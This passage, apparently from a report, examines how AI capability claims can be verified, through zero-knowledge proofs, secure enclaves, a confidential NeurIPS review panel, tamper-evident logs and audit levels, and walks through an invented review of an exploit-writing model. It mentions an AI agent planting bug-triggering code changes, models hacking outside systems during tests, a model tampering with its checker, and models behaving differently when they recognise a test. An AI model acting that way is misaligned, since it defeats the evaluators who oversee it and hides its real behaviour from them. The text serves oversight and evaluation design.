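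The cryptography correctly proved that Google's program had run and accepted a circuit, but the program could accept a circuit that exceeded the stated limits. Google corrected the program and published new proofs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits could find the mistakes only because Google had published the checking program with good instructions for using it. If a developer kept its checking program secret, readers would have to trust the program without that scrutiny.

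Trail of Bits argues that zero-knowledge proofs move trust instead of removing it. Readers depend less on the scientists' word and more on compilers, proof systems and the experts who build them. These tools also had serious faults in 2026.

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. A zkVM proves only that those instructions ran correctly, so a faulty translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong computation. Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs and found that 48 could cause wrong outputs on SP1, the zkVM that Google used. Existing programs rarely seem to trigger such bugs by accident. In 447 of 552 combinations of program and bug, the faulty and corrected compilers produced identical instructions, and the researchers found no difference in output in the rest. But an AI agent given 20 projects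 wrote harmless-looking changes that triggered a known bug in 11 of them, at about $40 per project. In one, a photo-editing program would have certified a picture as darkened without darkening it.

Proof systems have had bugs too. OtterSec (2026), a security company, reported flaws in six systems. According to *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, all six let a prover see a challenge before choosing a value that it should already have committed to. In the cola example, Ana could watch Ben swap the glasses. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports another 14 flaws in zkVMs, all now fixed. SP1 had a soundness flaw in versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2, according to the vulnerability database Vulners. Tan and colleagues describe how such a flaw cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million through a forged withdrawal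 in September 2026, although Payy's own part of the proof was correct.

The last step of Google's proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it, as Babbush and colleagues themselves point out.

Despite these failures, a zero-knowledge proof is still much better evidence than a developer's word. To deceive people, a developer would have to find a flaw that nobody else had noticed and hope it stayed hidden. Once somebody finds and fixes the flaw, only an honest developer can produce a new proof, as Google did.

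### How long the secret lasted

About two months after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published circuits that needed similar resources to Google's and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who had found the original improvement, explains that Schrottenloher worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. With Schrottenloher's paper, other researchers could check directly, without relying on Google's proof, that circuits of this size were possible.

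Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly and doubts that proofs of this kind can protect research for long. They attract attention to a problem few people were working on, and just knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from the proofs whom to threaten for the secret.

These objections are weaker for software flaws, which may need to stay secret for only a few months. But the public part of the proof includes the program's name and the kind of failure, which helps attackers know where to look. The companies behind the undisclosed findings of December 2026 would have the same problem, since a useful proof would probably have to identify the algorithm. Trail of Bits says a proof can persuade people to install a fix but cannot replace eventual disclosure, because defenders also need the technical details.

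### Proofs about the model

A proof of an exploit, like the exploit itself, shows only that the exploit works, not whether a model or a human engineer wrote it.

The developer could instead try to prove that a model whose weights have a certain hash produced this exploit. Such a statement is easy to get wrong. If the prompt stays secret, an engineer could write the exploit, paste it into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The statement would be true and the proof valid, even though the model had only copied the exploit. A better statement would specify that the prompt contained only the mail server's source code and a published instruction. Green and colleagues similarly warn that a proof of the wrong statement about an exploit can pass verification and still be "semantically meaningless".

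The same approach can cover a whole evaluation. In 2024, South and colleagues proposed using zkSNARKs, a type of short zero-knowledge proof, to verify evaluation results. A developer would publish a hash of the weights and prove that the model with those weights got a certain score on a test. The developer could not invent the score or switch models halfway through. But readers would still need to know the prompts, scaffold and budget.

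Proving a model's calculations has so far been too slow to do routinely with the largest models. The report on the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, explains that a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. If a proof took 10,000 times as long, one hour of the model's work would take more than a year to prove. Researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years, and the report describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Evaluations of hacking ability will probably be among the last for which proofs become practical, because a single attempt can use tens of millions of tokens.

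An alternative that takes less computation is to log the model's inputs and outputs and have someone independent rerun a sample of them. The main technical difficulty is that a model can give different outputs for the same input, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. At the workshop, a Harvard researcher presented a prototype that deals with this. But whoever reruns the model needs access to its weights, so the developer must either trust that person or use secure hardware.

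### Running a private test in a secure enclave

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them, and some questions about weapons may be too dangerous to share. Testing through an API reveals the questions to the developer, and giving the evaluator the weights instead would reveal the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls protection for both sides "mutual privacy" and argues that current methods do particularly little to protect evaluators.

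A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software the enclave is running. A private test could work like this:

1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that will run the model, mark its answers and output only the score. Both inspect the program and compute its hash.
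2. The enclave loads the program, and the processor signs an attestation that includes the program's hash.
3. Both sides check the signature with the chip maker's public keys and confirm that the hash matches.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and outputs a signed result with the score and the hashes of the weights and questions.

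Outsiders can check the signature without seeing the model or the questions. If the developer later lets someone examine the model, that person can also check that its hash matches the one in the result. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes audits of this general kind that let auditors and users verify whether a model complies with a standard.

The enclave runs the model directly without proving each calculation, so it is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof. But it can give a valid signature to a misleading result. If the agreed program gives the model too few tokens to finish its tasks, the enclave will correctly attest to a score of zero.

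### What the pilots have tested

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has run several trials. Its main tool is a software library called PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which a researcher proposes questions remotely and the model's owner approves them. This protects the owner but presumably reveals the researcher's questions to them.

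An enclave can remove that weakness. In a small pilot published in December 2024, OpenMined worked with staff from AISI and Anthropic to test a model inside an enclave on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, an open-source model stood in for Anthropic's models, while AISI hosted the biology questions. The pilot therefore tested whether the method was workable, but Anthropic did not have to trust the method with a valuable secret.

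A later trial used real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind took part with the auditing organisation AVERI. MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied unpublished questions. OpenMined has an interest in presenting its software as a success, but Google's participation suggests that at least one leading developer finds the protection good enough for some tests. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and hopes they will inform voluntary standards.

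### Limits of enclaves

Anyone relying on an enclave must trust the company that designs the chip and manages its keys. Anyone who steals the signing keys can produce attestations for software that never ran. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependence on hardware makers.

Physical access is another weakness, because if the test runs in the developer's own data centre, the developer controls the machine that is supposed to keep it out. The AViD report warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the BadRAM attack showed that tampering with a computer's memory can undermine them. Sealed enclosures and tamper sensors would make such attacks harder. The two sides could also use a data centre that neither controls, although the developer would then have to send its encrypted weights off site.

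The largest models are too big for most current enclaves. Their weights can take up several terabytes and must be spread across many chips, which existing enclaves do not handle well. The models most likely to have new dangerous capabilities are therefore the hardest to test inside one.

In hacking tests, evaluators also need the test records to catch a model that cheats. The enclave could give the records only to the evaluators, but the records may contain working exploits for unfixed flaws. The developer would then have to trust the evaluators to protect those exploits.

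## Designing a confidential artifact review for AI capability claims

A confidential review would let independent reviewers set tasks for an unreleased model, examine the dangerous results in private and publish a short verdict. Security conferences already have much of the necessary procedure. Three papers from 2026 add a review panel for AI claims, tamper-evident records of experiments, and a scale for how much readers can rely on an outside audit.

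### What carries over from conferences

USENIX's rules for reviewing embargoed exploits confidentially would also suit AI capability claims. So would its period for reviewers and authors to exchange messages, because a missing file should not count against a true claim.

Conference reviewers can usually run an artifact on their own computers. A leading AI model is too large for that, and no developer would send something so valuable to volunteers, so the reviewers would have to run their test where the model is hosted.

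A model can also solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt. Reviewers therefore need many runs and a rule, fixed in advance, for how many successes are enough.

Most conference reviewers fit the work around their studies or jobs. Testing a claim about an unreleased model could take a team several weeks, and foreign intelligence services would have reason to target the team. Its members would need pay, background checks and secure computers.

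The hardest difference to handle is what happens after an embargo. Once users have installed the fix for a flaw, the exploit loses most of its value, and researchers can publish it for everyone to check. A model that writes exploits stays dangerous no matter how many flaws maintainers fix, and so do the prompts and scaffold that bring out the ability. The public may never see the evidence, so a reviewer's mistake could go uncorrected for years.

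### The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe and three colleagues at the University of Oxford propose a confidential review for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. It would cover papers arguing that a leading model is safe enough to release, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. To prevent authors from avoiding review through cautious wording, it would also cover any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, self-replication, strategic deception or help with weapons of mass destruction, whatever the result.

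Authors would first complete a claim inventory. For each safety claim, they would list the artifacts a reader needs to check it, how openly they will share them, and what remains uncertain. A scope statement would then name the checkpoint, the test environment, and the tools used for elicitation and scoring. If the scope statement is missing or vague, the claim counts as limited in scope, however much the authors disclose.

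The proposal has three tiers of disclosure:

| Tier | When it applies | What authors share | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | The full claim |
| Controlled | Release is risky, but confidential review is feasible | Artifacts with a panel; methods, results and reasons for redactions with the public | A strong claim with qualifications |
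| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | The claim and the reasons nobody may check it | Background only, not "below the threshold" or "safe to release" |

Authors can keep all their evidence secret, but then they may not base a strong conclusion on it. A paper whose main result depended on restricted evidence would not qualify as an empirical safety paper.

A panel of five to seven people serving three-year terms would review controlled evidence about weapons, hacking or deception. Members would come from universities, government AI institutes and evaluation organisations that do not get most of their money from one developer. They would have to step aside if they had written a paper with one of the authors in the past five years or received funding from the company in the past two. Company researchers could advise the panel but not vote.

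These rules are meant to prevent capture, in which reviewers come to serve the companies they review. They cover reviewers' past ties to a company better than their hopes of future access. The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* apparently mentions evaluators who fear losing API access if they speak out, which one reader considered its best criticism. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

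The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, addresses this fear more directly. Its more than 100 signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering result. They also want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Many signatories run such organisations and would gain from the extra work. Even so, a company that met these conditions would find it hard to buy a favourable verdict.

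A host institution that already handles sensitive material, such as a government AI institute, would keep the artifacts. The conference would choose the host by expertise, so authors could not pick a lenient one. Panel members would work on the host's secure system, which would log their access and not allow local copies. Only the host would know the authors' names, but this may not achieve much, because so few companies build leading models that the panel could often guess whose work it was reviewing.

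Reviewers can leak or misuse what they learn even when the computers they use are secure. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack, and that an honest one who works for several developers could accidentally carry one company's methods to another. They suggest accounts that expire automatically, staff screening, and access limited to what each person needs.

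The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who see an exploit, so limiting access helps. If each person who sees it has a 1% chance of leaking it, seven reviewers have a 6.8% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99^7), while two have a 2% chance. Two reviewers could examine the exploits while the others judge the test plan and the statistics.

The panel would publish an adequacy statement of 200 to 500 words with each paper. Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer claims that its model stays below a weapons-related threshold on 2,400 prompts. The panel finds the claim "adequately supported within the stated scope" but notes three weaknesses. The AI that scored the answers disagreed with most human judges about 8% of the time, the test used no agent scaffold, and nobody checked whether the model recognised that it was being tested. These caveats are useful,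 but the verdict seems generous, given how much a better scaffold improved GPT-4 Turbo's results in 2024.

The panel would start with a pilot of at most five papers per conference cycle, which the proposal estimates would take 200 to 300 panel-hours. That is 40 to 60 hours per paper, or roughly 6 to 12 hours from each member. In that time, members could read the protocol and a sample of transcripts and decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but they could not run many new tests. The panel would therefore mostly judge the developer's own evidence, which is a weaker check than reproducing the results.

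The proposal would introduce the inventory and scope statement in the first year because they need no secure systems or new contracts. The panel would follow in the second year. In the third year, accepted papers would carry a label such as "Confidentially Reviewed", similar to an ACM badge.

### Why a developer would take part

AI companies do not need a conference's approval to announce a capability. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on its own websites, and governments and maintainers took notice. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still submit important work to NeurIPS for the prestige of peer review, and that readers can infer something about a claim if a company refuses even a confidential review. This answer is reasonable for research papers but weak for product announcements.

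Customers and governments have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and they expect insurers to create similar pressure. They concede that procurement rules would not reach the developers that do not sell to governments.

Developers may also have their own reasons to want their claims confirmed. The industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), acknowledged that outside assessments can help confirm safety claims. By September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had called for outside evaluators to work inside developers. It is still unclear how much freedom those evaluators will have, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

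A review body could reduce its dependence on conferences by accepting claims published anywhere, including company blogs. It could also publish which developers it had invited and whether each had agreed.

### What changes when the claim is that a danger exists

The Oxford proposal mainly concerns claims that a model is safe. Its rules would also cover a paper reporting that a model can write exploits, because such a paper reports a test of hacking, but several of the rules would work differently.

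When nobody is allowed to check a claim that a model is safe, it is sensible to treat the claim as weaker, since the developer then lacks support for a release. If people discount a warning in the same way, they may fail to prepare for a real danger. Reviewers should still call the evidence weak, but others can act on it when precautions are inexpensive. For example, a 10% chance of preventing a $50 million loss is worth $5 million on average, which would justify a $1 million precaution even though a 10% chance is not confirmation.

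Elicitation is also easier when a developer claims that its model is dangerous. The developer wants the model to succeed, so reviewers can ask for the developer's best scaffold. Their main concern is then that the model may have received hidden help, such as hints from an engineer or answers stored in the scaffold. To test a claim of safety, reviewers must instead try to bring out abilities that the developer may have missed or would prefer not to find, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that the model may behave more safely if it recognises the test.

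Finally, a test that confirms a dangerous capability creates new dangerous material. The records of a model that refuses every harmful request contain mostly refusals, but if the model writes 40 exploits, the reviewers have to protect them.

### Signed records of experiments

K-Veritas, the program Keita and Homan built to produce signed records, monitors an experiment while it runs. It saves the output, hashes the source files before and after the run, and measures processor and memory use every second. It then combines everything into one hash and sends only that hash to an independent service, which signs it with a key the researcher never holds, so any later change to the record would be detectable.

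The signed record also counts every run made under K-Veritas, including failed and interrupted ones. This makes it harder to run an experiment 500 times and report only the success. A researcher could still hide failed runs by making them outside K-Veritas, but reviewers can prevent this by starting all the runs themselves.

For AI agents, the program records chosen types of action, such as commands and messages, before they take effect. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one. If an engineer sends the model a hint at step 40 and later deletes that entry, step 41 will still contain the deleted entry's hash, so anyone checking the log will find the gap. Reviewers could use such a log to test whether a model worked unaided, but only if every message to the model had to pass through the recorder.

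Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the computer's operating system can feed the program false readings. The program has another weakness when the model runs behind an API. A recorder on the reviewers' computers captures what they send and receive, but not which weights produced the answers or whether a person intervened on the developer's servers. A recorder on those servers could capture more, but the developer controls the servers.

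Companies that want to reveal little could use a minimal signed record with only the final scores, times, software versions and random seeds. That would not be enough to support a capability claim, because it leaves out the prompts, scaffold and budget. Keita and Homan expect conferences to require signed records in three to eight years, but a review panel could use them immediately.

### Levels of assurance

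Readers also need to know whether reviewers could have caught a developer that was trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits, which are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3 that Charnock and colleagues proposed:

| Level | Time | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several checkpoints, some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
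| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

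The paper gives the cost figures "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026, its authors considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 perhaps in 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

These levels describe audits of a company's safety practices, which are much broader than a check of one claim, but the idea behind them applies to any review. At AAL-1, auditors accept many of the company's statements, so their verdict protects readers from careless developers better than from dishonest ones. Reviewers of a single claim could reach a firmer conclusion at that level if they set the tasks and observed the runs themselves.

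### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that "this model turns at least half of a set of known flaws into working exploits, unaided, for under $1,000 each", and a host institution appoints a panel to review the claim. The claim and all the numbers below are invented. The last column of the table shows which steps come from existing rules or proposals and which are only illustrations.

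| Step | Rule in this example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Developer names the checkpoint, publishes hashes of the weights and scaffold, and freezes both | Scope statement from Vishwarupe and colleagues; hashes and freeze are illustrations |
| Plan | Panel records the tests and pass rule before the first run | Brundage and colleagues |
| Targets | Panel draws 60 flaws at random from its own list of 300 | Illustration |
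| Test site | Targets run on isolated machines at the host; weights stay with the developer | Secure host from Vishwarupe and colleagues; the rest is an illustration |
| Runs | One budget of $1,000 for each flaw | Illustration |
| Pass rule | At least 37 successes | Illustration |
| Logs | Signed record of every run and action | Keita and Homan |
| Retention | Reviewers keep nothing; host keeps a locked archive for two years | Reviewers' rule from USENIX; archive is an illustration |
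| Result | Short public statement with conditions for expiry | Vishwarupe and colleagues; Brundage and colleagues |

The panel and developer first agree on what the terms in the claim mean. A "working exploit" must give the attacker an agreed level of control in at least eight of ten fresh copies of the target. "Unaided" means that no person sends the model anything after a run starts, though the scaffold may send automatic messages. The developer must also report how long its engineers spent on the scaffold, because that work is also human help.

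"Under $1,000 each" could mean a spending limit for each flaw or an average cost per success. The panel sets a limit of $1,000 per flaw, including all attempts at it, and also calculates the average. It converts the limit into tokens because the developer sets the price of its own unreleased model, and could halve the apparent cost by halving that price. At $10 per million tokens, $1,000 buys 100 million tokens.

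**Choosing the targets.** The panel compiles the list of flaws and makes the random draw only after the developer has published its hashes. If the developer chose the flaws, it could pick ones on which the model had already succeeded. The panel uses flaws with published fixes but no published exploits, so the model cannot have memorised the answers and a leak would do less harm than if the flaws were unfixed.

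The list includes only flaws that an expert has privately shown to be exploitable. Otherwise, a capable model could fail because some tasks were impossible. If 65% of the flaws were exploitable, a sample of 60 would contain about 39 solvable tasks, and the model would have to solve 37 of them to pass.

**Isolating the test.** The targets have no internet connection, to reduce the risk that the model hacks outside systems during the test. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures from the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each done this. A gateway connects the test site to the developer's servers and passes only the model's requests and answers.

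This arrangement lets the developer see the targets once the runs begin. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the kind of secure environment that could prevent this, but not yet for the largest models. The panel therefore runs all 60 tasks within 48 hours to limit the time available for faking results. If a specialist needs 80 hours to write one exploit, faking 37 would take 2,960 hours of work, which would require about 62 specialists working nonstop for the full 48 hours.

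The panel also asks a secret set of questions before and after the runs to check that the model has not changed.

To support a claim that a model succeeds "at least half" the time, the panel requires 37 successes in 60 attempts. A model that succeeds exactly half the time would reach 37 in 4.6% of such tests. If the panel required only 30, a model with a true success rate of 45% would pass about 26% of the time by luck.

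This rule often fails models that are only slightly better than claimed. A model with a true rate of 70% would pass about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 60% would pass only 45% of the time. A developer that expects 60% should ask for about 210 targets to have a 90% chance of passing a similar test.

By the same calculation, 23 or fewer successes would contradict the claim under the test conditions. Any result from 24 to 36 would leave the claim unresolved, and the panel would have to report it as unresolved instead of as a failure.

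The panel tests 60 different flaws rather than 20 flaws three times each, because repeating a test on one flaw provides little information about the others. It repeats ten of the tasks to see how much the results vary, but does not count these extra runs towards the 37.

The automatic checker marks 43 runs as successes. Two panel members read the logs of all 43 and find that in two of them the model tampered with the checker instead of exploiting the flaw. They count these two as failures, which leaves 41 successes.

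The 41 successful runs cost $400 on average, and the 19 failures each used the full $1,000. The total is $35,400 (41 × $400 + 19 × $1,000), or $863 for each working exploit. The claim of "under $1,000 each" therefore holds whether or not the failed runs are counted. If every run had used its whole budget, the average cost per working exploit would have been $60,000 / 41 ≈ $1,463, and the claim would not have held with the failures included.

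**Staff and cost.** Installing and checking one target might take a day, so 60 targets would take about 480 working hours. Reading logs and writing the verdict could bring the total to 700 hours. At $150 an hour, the staff would cost $105,000. Computing, including the repeated runs, would add at most $70,000, for a total of $175,000. That is less than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for AAL-1 because the review covers only one claim. The sum is small for a leading AI company, but the 700 hours are more than twice what the Oxford proposal allows for five papers.

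Qualified reviewers may be harder to find than funding. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including doctoral students, and letting specialists work under a lead auditor responsible for the whole review. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for new outside evaluators, but learning to judge an exploit takes more than guidance. AI agents could install many of the targets, freeing experts to read the logs. Even then, a review body would have to reserve full reviews for the few claims that would change what governments or maintainers do.

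The developer pays the host in advance, whatever the outcome. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is not enough to make reviewers independent, because reviewers may still hope for more work from the same company. Paying for reviews from a fund financed by all the large developers would weaken the incentive to please any one of them.

**Publishing the result.** The host announces the review before the runs begin, so the developer cannot quietly abandon a test that is going badly. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the panel records its objections, but the developer cannot change the verdict. The published statement might read:

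> The model wrote working exploits for 41 of 60 randomly chosen flaws (68%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 80%). This supports the developer's claim that it can exploit at least half. We found no sign of human help in the run logs. The limit for each flaw was $1,000, or 100 million tokens at the developer's price, and each working exploit cost $863 on average, including failed runs. All the flaws were public, fixed and known to be exploitable. We did not test whether the model can find new flaws or evade active defenders. We relied on the developer's word that its servers were running the named checkpoint.

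The statement also includes the assurance level, which is AAL-1 here because of that last sentence. It does not cover whether models already on sale could do the same. Testing one of them on the same 60 flaws would show whether it could, for at most another $60,000.

The host stores the logs and exploits in an encrypted archive in case a later dispute needs investigating, and publishes the archive's hash. The reviewers keep no copies. The host and the panel's chair each hold half of the key, so neither can open the archive alone. After two years, the host deletes the exploits unless someone has challenged the verdict.

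The developer keeps the checkpoint and scaffold for the same two years because a second panel would need the same model to repeat the test, as Charnock and colleagues note.

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose stating the conditions on which each verdict depends and downgrading the verdict when they change. In the example, the verdict covers one checkpoint with one scaffold, so it stops applying to the developer's current system when either changes.

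Claims that a model is dangerous usually stay accurate longer than claims that it is safe. If the tested checkpoint could write exploits, its successor probably can too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. A finding that a checkpoint could not write them may become misleading as soon as the developer trains the model further or builds a better scaffold. Reviewers should therefore repeat the tests that found no danger before repeating the others.

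The panel would need new targets for each review, because the old ones have already been on the developer's servers. With 300 flaws on the list and 60 used in each review, the panel could test five checkpoints before it had to compile more.
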